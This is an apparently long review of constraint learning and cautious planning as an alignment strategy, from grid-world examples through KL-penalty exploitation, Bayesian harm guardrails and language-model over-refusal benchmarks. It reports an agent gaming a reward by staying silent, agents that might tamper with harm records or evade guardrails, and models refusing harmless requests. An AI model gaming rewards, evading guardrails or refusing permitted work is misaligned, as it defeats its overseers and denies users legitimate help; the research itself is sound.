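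Even when an agent knows its constraints, a policy that satisfies them in training may break them in deployment, because the real environment differs from the simulator. Sun, He and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*.

### Learning where failure is inevitable

Even when the assumptions are correct, a user may misinterpret the learned constraint. The example of the truck too close to a wall to stop illustrated the result of Qadri and colleagues. They call the states in which something has already gone wrong the failure set $\mathcal{F}$. The backward reachable tube, $\mathrm{BRT}(\mathcal{F})$, is the larger set of states from which nothing the system does can guarantee that it avoids failure under the worst possible disturbances, such as wind.

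In their proof, an expert who must never enter $\mathcal{F}$ must also stay out of the tube, because entering it would lead to failure. Conversely, an expert who avoids the tube also avoids $\mathcal{F}$, which lies inside it. Both rules therefore permit the same policies and make the same ones optimal, so no set of safe demonstrations can show which rule the expert follows.

To see which of the two a learner recovers, they consider a classifier that compares where an unconstrained policy goes with where the expert goes:

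$$\hat c(s) = \log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)} .$$

Here $\rho$ is how often each policy visits state $s$. If the unconstrained policy has some chance of reaching every state and the expert has some chance of reaching every safe state, the ratio is infinite exactly on the tube. This condition is hard to meet with one task, but many tasks with the same constraint can together cover the safe states.

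Qadri and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that had to avoid a circular obstacle of radius 1. An agile version could change its speed and heading about twice as fast as a sluggish one. They collected roughly 200 demonstrations for each version and applied Kim and colleagues' multi-task method. The learned constraints resembled the true tubes, which they computed with a numerical solver. They attribute the errors to states the demonstrations covered poorly. The sluggish car's forbidden region was larger, although the obstacle was the same size. For the agile car, the tube was almost the same as the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers missed the difference because they commonly used agile systems.

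A constraint learned from the sluggish car would restrict an agile one too much, and might leave it with no permitted way to do its task. The agile car's constraint is roughly the obstacle itself, which is correct for any car, but a sluggish car would have to plan far enough ahead to use it safely. If its controller checked only whether the next state was forbidden, the car would brake too late.

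Qadri and colleagues also expect a constraint to be too restrictive when it is transferred from a moderately agile system to a less agile one. This seems too pessimistic if the second system differs only in having a narrower range of controls. If the first system can't stay safe from a given state, neither can the second, so forbidding that state doesn't restrict the second system unnecessarily.

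One proposed way to recover the failure set itself is to learn constraints from systems with different dynamics and keep only the states that every learned constraint rules out. If a truck's demonstrations rule out the last 40 metres before a wall and a bicycle's rule out the last 5, the overlap is the last 5 metres.

The tube is more useful than the failure set for some purposes, such as training a safety filter, which changes a controller's action as little as possible to keep the system safe. A filter has to act before failure becomes unavoidable, so it needs the tube. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses the learned constraint to train such a filter. In four simulated tasks, the filter performed about as well as one trained with the true safety labels. The method assumes that the expert follows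 a known controller wherever that is safe. If the expert departs from this controller for a reason other than safety, the learner will forbid safe states that the expert skipped.

### Penalties and constraints in a new environment

Some methods avoid learning a separate constraint. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) presents a simpler form of constraint inference that matched or outperformed earlier methods on a range of simulated control tasks. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines what is lost in such a simplification, comparing learning a constraint with learning a correction to the known reward, which is in effect a penalty.

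The penalty takes less data to learn. The bound on the number of samples is smaller by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, or 100 when $\gamma = 0.9$. The extra samples are used to estimate which actions would have earned more reward than the expert's.

A penalty that explains the demonstrations may still be too small for a new task. On the map, a penalty of 2.5 for entering cell a makes route A worth −6.5, which explains why an optimal expert prefers B, worth −6. If B closes, the only alternative to A is C, worth −10, so the agent takes A and enters cell a, breaking the one rule for which the demonstrations gave strong evidence.

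Yue and colleagues tested both approaches in four grid worlds. In the new environments, the reward for reaching the goal rose from 1 to between 2 and 15, and the chance of a random action rose from 5% to 10%. The penalties converged faster in the original environments but led to unsafe policies in the new ones. With the learned constraints, costs fell to zero in the new environments and rewards approached the expert's. Testing a method only where it was trained can't reveal this difference.

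Their safety guarantee covers only hard constraints, and only in places where breaking the constraint would earn extra reward in both the original environment and the new one. Cell a meets this condition, but c doesn't, because route C was never worth taking while B was open. The guarantee doesn't apply to cumulative constraints, since a policy can visit a costly state and still stay within budget. Yue and colleagues argue that a learned cost is still preferable to a penalty in that case, because changes in the reward don't affect the learned cost.

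### Neural networks far from the data

Many methods estimate uncertainty by comparing the predictions of several networks. An ensemble trains the networks separately, while dropout, which UAICRL uses, gets them from a single network. If their predictions disagree, the learner treats the constraint as uncertain.

Disagreement between networks can fail as an uncertainty estimate where a planner needs it. Suppose ten networks use a state's distance from the expert's path to predict whether the state is forbidden. Their training data contain allowed states up to 2 metres away and states labelled forbidden at 3 metres, so each network puts the boundary somewhere in between. At 2.5 metres, their predicted probabilities that the state is forbidden might range from 17% to 83%. At 30 metres, all ten could be more than 99.9% sure that it is forbidden, although nobody has collected data there. A planner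 can therefore use the disagreement to see where the boundary might lie, but can't rely on it to detect missing data.

The structure of many neural networks tends to make their predictions confident far from the data. Many use the ReLU activation function, which makes their output piecewise linear before it is converted to a probability. Along a straight line away from the data, that output eventually changes at a constant rate, so the predicted probability usually approaches 0 or 1. A Gaussian process with a standard kernel instead returns to its prior, which is safer if the prior is sensible.

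Networks trained in the same way can also share the same mistake, like the false walls that Kim and colleagues couldn't remove by averaging.

Repeated demonstrations can also make methods such as CA-ICRL overconfident, because their Beta distributions can narrow as demonstrations accumulate. Suppose each trip along B adds a tenth of a vote for route C and a tenth against it. After ten trips the distribution is Beta(1, 1), with a standard deviation of 0.29. After 300 it is Beta(30, 30), with a standard deviation of 0.06, although the last 290 trips contained no new information about C. Whether a trained network would behave this way depends on how it weighs repeated trips. A user could test this by duplicating the dataset.

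### Checks to run before relying on the estimate

The most obvious check is to hold back some demonstrations and see how well the learner predicts them. These should come from tasks other than ordinary trips along B, which would favor {a, c} even if c is open, because {a, c} predicts them slightly better than {a} does. After 300 trips along B, the learner gives a probability of only 0.4% to an expert walking straight through c to get from one side of it to the other. If c is open, one such demonstration is enough to expose the error. Safe demonstrations can therefore reveal false constraints, but they can't prove that the learner has missed a rule.

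Researchers can check for missing rules by building constraints they already know into the test tasks. *ILCL* (2025), which learns rules about the order and timing of events, includes a typical test. For each of three tasks, the researchers trained policies with 5 or 10 random seeds and generated 1,000 trajectories from each policy. They then trained new policies in 4 or 10 unfamiliar environments per task and generated 1,000 trajectories from each. A trajectory counted as a violation if it broke the true rule at any step.

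As in the tests by Subramanian and colleagues, a violation rate doesn't show whether the learner's stated uncertainty is right. To check that, a test should include some planted rules that have no effect on the demonstrations, such as a ban on c. The learner's probability for such a rule should stay close to the prior. The simulated expert should also differ from the learner's model of it. Otherwise the test can only confirm that the learner calculates correctly, as with the 500,000 runs that Chou and colleagues drew from their planner's own belief.

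With many planted rules, researchers can draw a calibration curve by grouping the learner's predictions by stated probability and counting how often each group is right. Suppose cell a is forbidden in all of 1,000 simulated buildings and cell c is forbidden in half of them. After watching a perfect expert make 300 trips in each building, the learner is more than 99% sure that both cells are forbidden. It is right about a every time and about c half the time, but a single curve would combine these into 75%. Researchers should therefore draw separate curves for places the expert had a reason to enter and places it didn't. They also need many cases to check high probabilities, since 100 correct predictions in a row support only an error rate below about 3%.

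Another check is to change the assumptions and run the inference again. The table shows the probability that c is forbidden after 300 trips along B, for different priors and assumed levels of rationality:

| Assumed expert | Prior 0.1 | Prior 0.5 | Prior 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| β = 1 | 0.96 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| β = 2 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Perfect optimiser | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

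Varying $\beta$ shows that the apparent evidence comes almost entirely from the assumed error rate. Someone who varied only the prior at $\beta = 1$ could miss this and think the data had settled the question, because the answer would hardly change. It seems reasonable to trust a conclusion only if it holds when both the prior and $\beta$ are varied.

Finally, the learner can reserve some probability for an "other" hypothesis, meaning that none of its candidates is right. This hypothesis needs its own likelihood, such as an equal chance of each route. Suppose "other" starts at 1%, the learner assumes $\beta = 1$, and the expert takes B by day and C by night. After five day trips and five night trips, the probability of "other" exceeds 99%, and the agent should stop and ask for help. But this check wouldn't detect the mistake about c, because {a, c} predicts trips that all take B much better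 than "other" does.

The "other" hypothesis can still make a planner more careful. It gives no information about which states are safe, so a cautious planner should assume that, if "other" is true, any plan that leaves the demonstrated states is unsafe. If "other" has a probability of 5%, such a plan cannot meet a safety requirement stricter than 95%, however confident the learner is about the rules it has considered.

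## Caution about what is forbidden as a strategy for AI alignment

A planner that reserves some probability for all of its hypotheses being wrong will often keep a robot out of places the demonstrations never covered. Several AI safety researchers have proposed a similar policy for far more capable systems. If an agent is unsure whether its principals, the people it acts for, would forbid an action, it should avoid the action or ask them. The reason is that principals can't list in advance everything they would object to.

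Caution about what is forbidden is appealing because the agent wouldn't need a complete account of human values, as long as it could tell what it didn't know. But the argument assumes that the agent treats the true rule as a real possibility, that holding back is safe and still leaves the agent enough to do, that someone is available to answer its questions, and that developers choose cautious agents even when less cautious ones achieve more.

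### Treating a stated reward as evidence

Evidence about what is forbidden can come from a reward function that somebody wrote instead of a demonstration. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to cross lawns and dirt paths. Her reward function encourages the robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, so a robot that follows the function literally may drive into it.

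Their method treats Alice's function as evidence about what she wants in the environments she had in mind. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights she wrote and $w^*$ the weights that express what she really wants. A robot following $\tilde w$ in the training environment would produce average feature totals $\tilde\phi$, such as the number of steps on grass. The method assumes that

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big),$$

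so Alice probably wrote a function that leads to good behaviour in training. Here $\beta$ measures how good she is at designing rewards. No route in the training environment crosses lava, so her function provides no evidence about the weight on lava, and the posterior for that weight is the same as the prior. Lava is in the same position as cell c.

The robot samples possible weights $w_i$ from the posterior and plans for the worst of them. Suppose a direct path is worth 10 plus the unknown weight on lava, a detour is worth 8, and the sampled lava weights are −20, 0 and 20. The direct path is worth 10 on average but −10 in the worst case, so the robot takes the detour.

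Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in grid worlds where 5% of the cells were lava. In the hardest versions, the robot had no feature for lava and saw only 50 numbers per cell, whose distribution depended on the terrain. Robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. Inverse reward design worked well when the reward depended directly on the 50 numbers. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier had first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, the literal robots because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, and the others because the behaviour that inverse reward design had to explain was based on the classifier's labels, which aren't a linear function of the 50 numbers.

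The researchers acknowledge that the same caution would keep the robot away from a giant pot of gold, since Alice's function provides no evidence about gold either. They expect that asking her follow-up questions will be essential. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) offers another source of evidence by combining reward functions that a designer wrote separately for several environments. As with demonstrations from several tasks, an environment with lava could settle whether the robot should avoid it.

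### Staying close to approved examples

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) applies caution to the goal itself. In its example, a system learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and then has to make more screwdrivers. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may also accept extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheap to produce but useless. The narrowest rule accepts only the 10,000 examples, so the system makes nothing because it can't copy any of them exactly.

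Taylor and colleagues want a "conservative concept" between the two, and suggest that it could include only objects that are unambiguously screwdrivers. Such a concept is much like the guaranteed-safe set in a version space, and can likewise be too small to be useful. They say it isn't yet clear what a reasonable conservative concept is, or even whether such concepts form a natural category.

A system could be conservative about its methods as well. The page *Conservative concept boundary* on Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, considers an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. If the AI had a conservative concept of a smile, it wouldn't fill the world with microscopic smiley faces. If it also used only familiar methods, it wouldn't invent new drugs to make people smile, but it might give them heroin. Familiar actions can be terrible too, and Arbital presents conservatism as one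 component of a safe system rather than a solution.

### Why staying close to a learned imitator can fail

Developers who fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning already encourage the new policy to stay close to a base model that predicts human text, by penalising its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from that model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this may not protect against a capable agent. The penalty measures distance from the base model, which is only an estimate of what trusted people would do.

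Suppose the expert on the map would never enter cell c, but a learned imitator gives it a 0.5% chance because it has too little data to rule this out. An agent that always enters c diverges from the imitator by only $-\ln 0.005 \approx 5.3$ nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), although its divergence from the expert is infinite. A budget of 10 nats would let an agent always do something that the imitator does with a probability of 1 in 22,026.

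The theorem in the paper concerns an idealised Bayesian imitator that considers every computable policy and gives simpler ones more weight. For each model of the demonstrator, there is a twin that behaves identically until some event $E$ happens for the first time and then pursues reward. No data from before $E$ can distinguish the two. The imitator must therefore keep some probability on the twin, and an agent that waits for $E$ can exploit it. The divergence needed for near-optimal reward is at most about

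$$d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\xi) \ \text{bits}.$$

Each $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes the reward objective $U$, the event $E$, or the product of the target value $v$ and the probability $\xi$ that the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant $d$ covers a few standard routines. If the total were 14 bits, the divergence would be 9.7 nats, within a budget of 10 nats. More demonstrations help only by making the remaining unprecedented events more complicated to describe, and this complexity grows extremely slowly.

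Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, a language model. An agent played a teacher and received reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and gave half the maximum reward, so the agent learned to say nothing, and the student replied with nothing. Starting this pattern used most of the agent's KL budget, but continuing it used little more. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the original model's transcripts above those of the agent with a 10-nat budget in 85% of cases, and above those of the agent with a 20-nat budget in 89%.

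The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theorem. The theorem relies on reward-seeking being simple to describe, whereas silence was a simple policy for reasons unrelated to its high reward. The researchers also did only seven training runs and discarded one because its agent hadn't learned to earn enough reward. Still, the experiment shows how an agent can take a single penalty for leaving human-like behaviour and then stay away from it.

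Their remedy is a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a top set of demonstrator models, each with a posterior probability of at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of itself and all the more probable models. It gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns it. Suppose one model predicts that, with B closed, the expert takes route C 90% of the time and waits 10% of the time, while another predicts that the expert always waits. The imitator then never takes C, waits 10% of the time, and asks for help the other 90%.

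If the set contains the true demonstrator, the imitator never makes an action more probable than the demonstrator does. An agent that stays within the KL budget relative to the imitator therefore also stays within it relative to the demonstrator. But nobody has a practical way to compute the imitator, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to substitute an ensemble of networks where mistakes could be catastrophic.

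### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

An agent can be pessimistic about the world as well as about the demonstrator. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that works as follows:

1. Rank the possible models of the world by posterior probability, and keep the most probable ones until they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of the total.
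2. Find the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst of these models.
3. Sample one model of the world and one model of the mentor from the posterior, and estimate how much reward the mentor would earn.
4. If that exceeds the worst-case reward from step 2 by more than a random margin, let the mentor choose the action. Do the same if the worst-case reward is zero. Otherwise follow the policy from step 2.

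Here $\beta$ sets the degree of pessimism, and has nothing to do with an expert's rationality. The main theorem says that, for an event $E$ that has never happened, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)} ,$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world model $\mu$. The proof uses another twin, which matches the true world until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the twin stays among the models the agent considers. Causing $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers to the mentor. The constant $c_E$ is the twin's prior probability divided by that of the true model.

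The theorem's strength is that nobody has to describe $E$ to the agent, or even recognise it when it happens. But the theorem requires the true world to be among the agent's models, and $E$ to be easy enough to compute that its twin is among them too. It also requires the real rewards to always stay above some positive minimum, and the mentor to be someone who wouldn't cause $E$.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If describing $E$ adds 20 bits to the model, $c_E$ is about one in a million. Even with $w(\mu) = 0.5$, keeping the risk below 1% requires $1-\beta$ to be about 5 in a billion. Cohen and Hutter point out that a period of mentor-led actions can raise the probability of the true model. But it can't raise $c_E$, because the twin predicts the results of those actions equally well.

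The agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. It can also outperform the mentor. In one example, a mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a coin, although heads earns twice as much, and the agent learns to choose heads more often.

### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same reasoning in a guardrail that checks another system's proposed actions. It compares the guardrail to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. A majority vote could overrule that member, but if the committee acts only when its most worried member considers the risk acceptable, the true risk must be acceptable too. The method removes theories with too little support so that wildly implausible fears don't determine every decision.

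Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory, $D$ the data, $x$ the proposed action and its context, and $H=1$ the event that harm occurs. The top set $\mathcal{T}_\alpha$ follows the same rule as for the pessimistic imitator. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every time and for every action,

$$P(H=1\mid x,\tau^*,D)\;\le\;\max_{\tau\in\mathcal{T}_\alpha} P(H=1\mid x,\tau,D).$$

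The true risk is no higher than the risk under the most cautious theory that is still plausible. When the data are independent draws from one distribution, the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm is eventually enough to bound the true risk. However, this result doesn't establish how much data is needed.

On the map, each of the four forbidden sets has a prior probability of 0.25, so $\delta = 0.05$ requires $\alpha$ below 0.0125. After two trips along B, the top set contains only {a} and {a, c}. The bound on harm is 100% for both route A and route C, so the guardrail rejects both. The guardrail would still reject C if the probability that c is forbidden were only 5%, because {a, c} would remain plausible.

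An experiment tested the guardrails in a simulated game with ten options and up to 25 rounds. The agent had to learn which options earned the most, but a reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, explosions were frequent. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged the risk over all theories, which is disappointing because it requires more computation.

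Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many explosions when it was set to permit a 10% risk per action. An agent that took a 10% risk in all 25 rounds would have a 93% chance of an explosion.

### From harm bounds to an honest predictor

A guardrail needs reliable estimates of harm, and later work focuses on how to get them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without having goals of its own. It could estimate the harm from another AI's actions and reject the risky ones.

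Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a safety argument for such a system. The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor explains what people say instead of imitating it. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way over many questions, and the researchers argue that training gives it no push in that direction. Their bound is

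$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\, R_{\text{shell}} .$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some over others. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could multiply that by at most 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. But nobody has measured either number for a real system, so the result depends on informal arguments that both are small.

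The guarantee also has a different purpose from the 2024 bound. It covers hidden goals but not honest mistakes caused by missing data. An honest predictor could wrongly give c a low probability of being forbidden. The 2024 method would reject route C as long as {a, c} remained plausible, whereas the new guardrail relies on the predictor's estimate of the overall probability.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises a more basic objection, using formal results to argue that a guardrail can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful AI. If the guardrail has to be as intelligent as the system it checks, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted system. One answer is to do without the untrusted system, as the 2026 design does by putting any necessary agency in separate code that people can inspect. However, that code may be less capable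 than a trained agent, and the 2026 argument doesn't cover its safety.

### If the true rule isn't among the hypotheses

Each of these proposals assumes that the agent gives the truth some probability. If Alice's robot describes terrain by its colour values, for instance, there may be no weighting of those values that captures what she wants, and planning for the worst of the available weightings won't help. Cohen and Hutter include every computable world, which makes the assumption nearly harmless but the agent impossible to run. Bengio and colleagues (2024) suggest deriving bounds from partial theories, much as people tell cautious stories about what could go wrong, but leave this as an open problem.

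Caution helps when the true rule is one of several that the data can't separate. For example, the rules "cause no harm" and "cause no recorded harm" agree as long as the recording system works, so more data won't favour the right one. A learner that settled on the wrong rule might tamper with the records. Bengio and colleagues show that both rules stay in the top set with high probability if $\alpha$ is small enough. If the first rule counts tampering as harm, a guardrail that respects both can block the first attempt to tamper.

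A capable agent may also search for actions whose harm the guardrail underestimates. Optimisers cause this problem for any learned constraint, and the 2024 paper lists it as unsolved.

### If doing nothing is unsafe

Stopping is usually safe for a robot in a corridor, but not for a car on a motorway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into a version of this problem with worst-case planning, which needs a baseline to compare plans with. When they gave the starting state a value of zero under every sampled reward, the robot tended to stay there if it was very uncertain. Comparing plans with typical behaviour from training worked better in their tests, probably because the new maps resembled the training maps. They expect the right baseline to depend on the situation.

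The problem did not arise in the game with explosions, because the game ended when the guardrail rejected every option, and the agent lost only the reward it might still have earned. The results therefore do not cover cases in which refusing to act causes harm.

The 2026 design accounts for such cases by comparing the odds of harm from answering with the odds from abstaining. Suppose a medical system estimates a 10% risk of harm if it recommends a treatment and a 30% risk if it stays silent. A guardrail with a fixed limit of 5% would block the recommendation. The new guardrail would allow it, because recommending the treatment lowers the log-odds of harm by 1.35 compared with staying silent. This seems clearly better, but the decision now depends heavily on the estimated risk of doing nothing, and a system that exaggerated that risk could justify almost anything.

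Cohen and Hutter's agent instead hands control to its mentor when every action looks disastrous. This works only if the mentor can respond in time.

### Whether enough stays permitted

Cohen and Hutter's theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing an unprecedented disaster would also avoid curing a disease for the first time, if that event were equally easy to describe. Bengio and colleagues' 2024 paper notes that some simple theories will treat harmless actions as harmful no matter how much data the learner has. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also proposes that the guardrail reject scenarios whose probability is effectively zero, although an emergency can look very improbable until it happens.

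The main reply is that a mentor can set precedents. Once the mentor has walked through cell c, the agent no longer has to treat walking through it as unprecedented. With enough such precedents, the agent can match the mentor and sometimes do better. But if the mentor does something bad even once, the theorem no longer protects against the agent repeating it.

An alternative to staying close to the examples is to work out how a rule should apply in new situations. AXRP's *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast episode, discusses how to extend an AI's concepts sensibly when circumstances change, such as when an AI that has learned what a hot dog is sees a new combination of sausage and bread. This approach could permit much more, but it gives less protection, since an agent that extends a rule wrongly may act confidently on the mistake.

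Excessive caution can be hard to correct because it keeps people from seeing what they are missing. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) observes that a restriction might suppress the warning or argument that would reveal its flaws. A lack of complaints from a restricted system is therefore only weak evidence that its restrictions are sensible. Likewise, an agent that never enters c never finds out that c is an ordinary corridor.

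### Whether a mentor is available

A cautious agent can ask for help only if somebody is there to give it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) introduced an imitator that asks for help and showed that its need for help declines, in the sense that the sum of $\theta_t^3$ over all time is finite, where $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$.

That condition still allows many questions. If $\theta_t$ were $1/\sqrt t$, the condition would hold, but the agent would ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps and never stop completely. An AI that takes thousands of steps a minute could easily ask questions faster than its mentor can answer them. Cohen and Hutter prove only that their agent's probability of deferring approaches zero, and they don't bound how long that takes.

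Cohen and Hutter argue that a person may fail to notice that a sequence of actions is leading to disaster, yet still be very unlikely to take those actions by accident. Their agent relies on the mentor being unlikely to take such actions, which is easier to believe than that the mentor would recognise every danger. But the mentor has to choose actions in situations the agent has created, and these may be stranger than anything a person would have got into alone.

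The guarantee for imitating a mentor in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* also requires that the environment respond to an action in the same way regardless of who chose it. This may not hold when people are involved, since they may trust an instruction from a doctor and ignore the same one from a machine, or the reverse.

### Whether cautious systems can compete

Caution protects people only if developers use it. A company that removed a guardrail like the one in the explosion game could get more reward in the short run, and competitors might feel pressure to follow. Cohen and colleagues accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves, and describe their approach as a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

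LawZero, the non-profit behind the 2026 paper, argues in its statement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because honest training makes a predictor more accurate and also makes coordinated deception unlikely. If this is right, a company wouldn't have to accept worse predictions to get a safer predictor.

But the claim doesn't extend to agents. A guardrail with accurate predictions still has to reject some profitable actions, and running a second system as capable as the first could roughly double computing costs. A Scientist AI might also arrive too late if frontier systems keep improving quickly and remain expensive to match. More accurate predictions would reduce unnecessary refusals, which should make it easier to persuade developers to be cautious, but a competitor willing to take risks at other people's expense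 would still have an advantage.

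## Over-refusal and overstepping in language models

Companies that offer language models already have to balance caution against usefulness. A chatbot over-restricts itself when it declines a harmless question, which researchers call over-refusal. An agent, a model that can act through software tools, violates a constraint if it deletes a file or enters a system that its user never meant it to touch.

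Determining what a language model may do resembles constraint inference. Developers can train the model on only a limited number of examples, and users then bring requests and tools that none of the examples covered. The model will refuse needlessly if it treats everything unfamiliar as forbidden, and it will violate constraints if it avoids only what training clearly ruled out.

But the two problems also differ. ICRL methods usually learn from safe demonstrations alone, whereas developers also train language models on forbidden requests paired with refusals, which give the models direct evidence of what isn't allowed. The models also get written rules. A robot may have no evidence about cell c, but an instruction never to make purchases covers every online shop, even those that appear in no training example. Rules still need interpreting, since it isn't obvious whether a free trial that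 asks for a credit card is a purchase. Whether a request is acceptable also often depends on who is asking and why, as if cell c were open to some people and closed to others who looked the same.

Language models also rarely keep an explicit distribution over constraints. Starting from a pool of 7,664 prompts, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found between 9 and 144 prompts per model that the model sometimes answered and sometimes refused. A 30% refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean a 30% probability that the request is forbidden, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

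### Refusing harmless requests

Paul Röttger and colleagues released XSTest, an early test of over-refusal, in 2023. It has 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Llama 2, Meta's open model of that year, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. In 2024, Justin Cui and colleagues used language models to generate OR-Bench, a set of 80,000 harmless prompts that seem harmful, including about 1,000 especially hard ones. Models that refused more of the truly harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones.

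*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports that recent models have nearly saturated the classic tests but still have trouble with the hard part of OR-Bench. Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, left 23.6% of those prompts unanswered. The model itself refused only 6.2%, and a separate classifier blocked the other 17.4%. Retraining the model to refuse less would therefore still leave almost three-quarters of the unanswered prompts blocked.

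Measured refusal rates also depend on how researchers count refusals. On a set that also included harmful and controversial prompts, searching for typical refusal phrases gave a rate of 32.8% for GPT-5 mini and 7.0% for Opus 5. Judging the full responses gave 20.9% and 11.5%. The phrase search overcounts refusals by GPT-5 mini, which often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers anyway, and misses some by Opus 5, which refuses more conversationally.

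Rates can be much higher in specialised fields. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology research prompts, with 180 trials per model for each way of framing them. The table shows the percentage of trials that ended in a refusal:

| Model | Baseline | Range over four other framings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.2 | 94.4–100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6 | 80.6–87.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.6 | 0–35.6 |
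| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 4.4–31.1 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.6 | 0–86.7 |

Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the trials with benign prompts and all of those with borderline ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. The benign rate comes from only 12 prompts, but the gap between Opus 4.7 and the other models is too large to be due to chance. A refusal rate near zero doesn't prove good judgement, because some of the prompts were borderline. Nova Pro went from answering almost everything to refusing most of it when the framing changed, which suggests that it wasn't applying a stable rule about biology.

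Progress on written prompts hasn't fully carried over to speech and sound. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), three Gemini models refused between 48% and 56% of harmless audio queries on average, and Gemini 3 Flash did no better than Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The benchmark combines both errors in one score. If $T$ is the share of harmful requests a model refuses and $O$ the share of harmless ones, the score is

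$$\frac{2\,T\,(1-O)}{T+(1-O)} .$$

A model that refuses every request or none scores zero. But a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones scores 0.90, and so does one that refuses every harmful request and 18% of harmless ones. Which is better depends on how much harm would come from the 10% of harmful requests that the first model misses, which the score doesn't measure.

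### Answering the safe part of a request

Refusal training teaches a model to answer or refuse requests based on their apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows that this can cause both over-refusal and overstepping. OpenAI's o3 gave a full technical answer to a neutrally worded question about igniting a material used in fireworks, but flatly refused a slightly more suspicious version that asked for the same information.

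OpenAI's alternative, which it used for GPT-5, judges the answer instead of the person asking. Training has two stages:

1. A model reads a request together with the written safety policy and reasons about which of three responses fits: a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. A second model with access to the policy filters out unsafe answers. Developers then fine-tune the model on the remaining examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so that it learns to apply the policy from memory.
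2. In reinforcement learning, two reward models score each response from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness $h$ and one for safety $s$. The reward is $r = h \cdot s$.

A response with a severe violation has $s = 0$ and scores zero, however helpful it is. A response that doesn't do what the user asked can still count as helpful if it offers a useful and safe alternative.

Suppose a full answer has a helpfulness of 1, a general overview 0.6 and a bare refusal 0.1. The model assigns probability $p$ to the full answer being safe. Otherwise it is a severe violation and scores 0, so answering fully scores $p$ on average. If refusing is the only alternative, the model should answer fully whenever $p$ exceeds 0.1. If it can also give the overview, the threshold rises to 0.6. A good third option therefore makes caution worthwhile in more cases, much as a safe detour would on the map.

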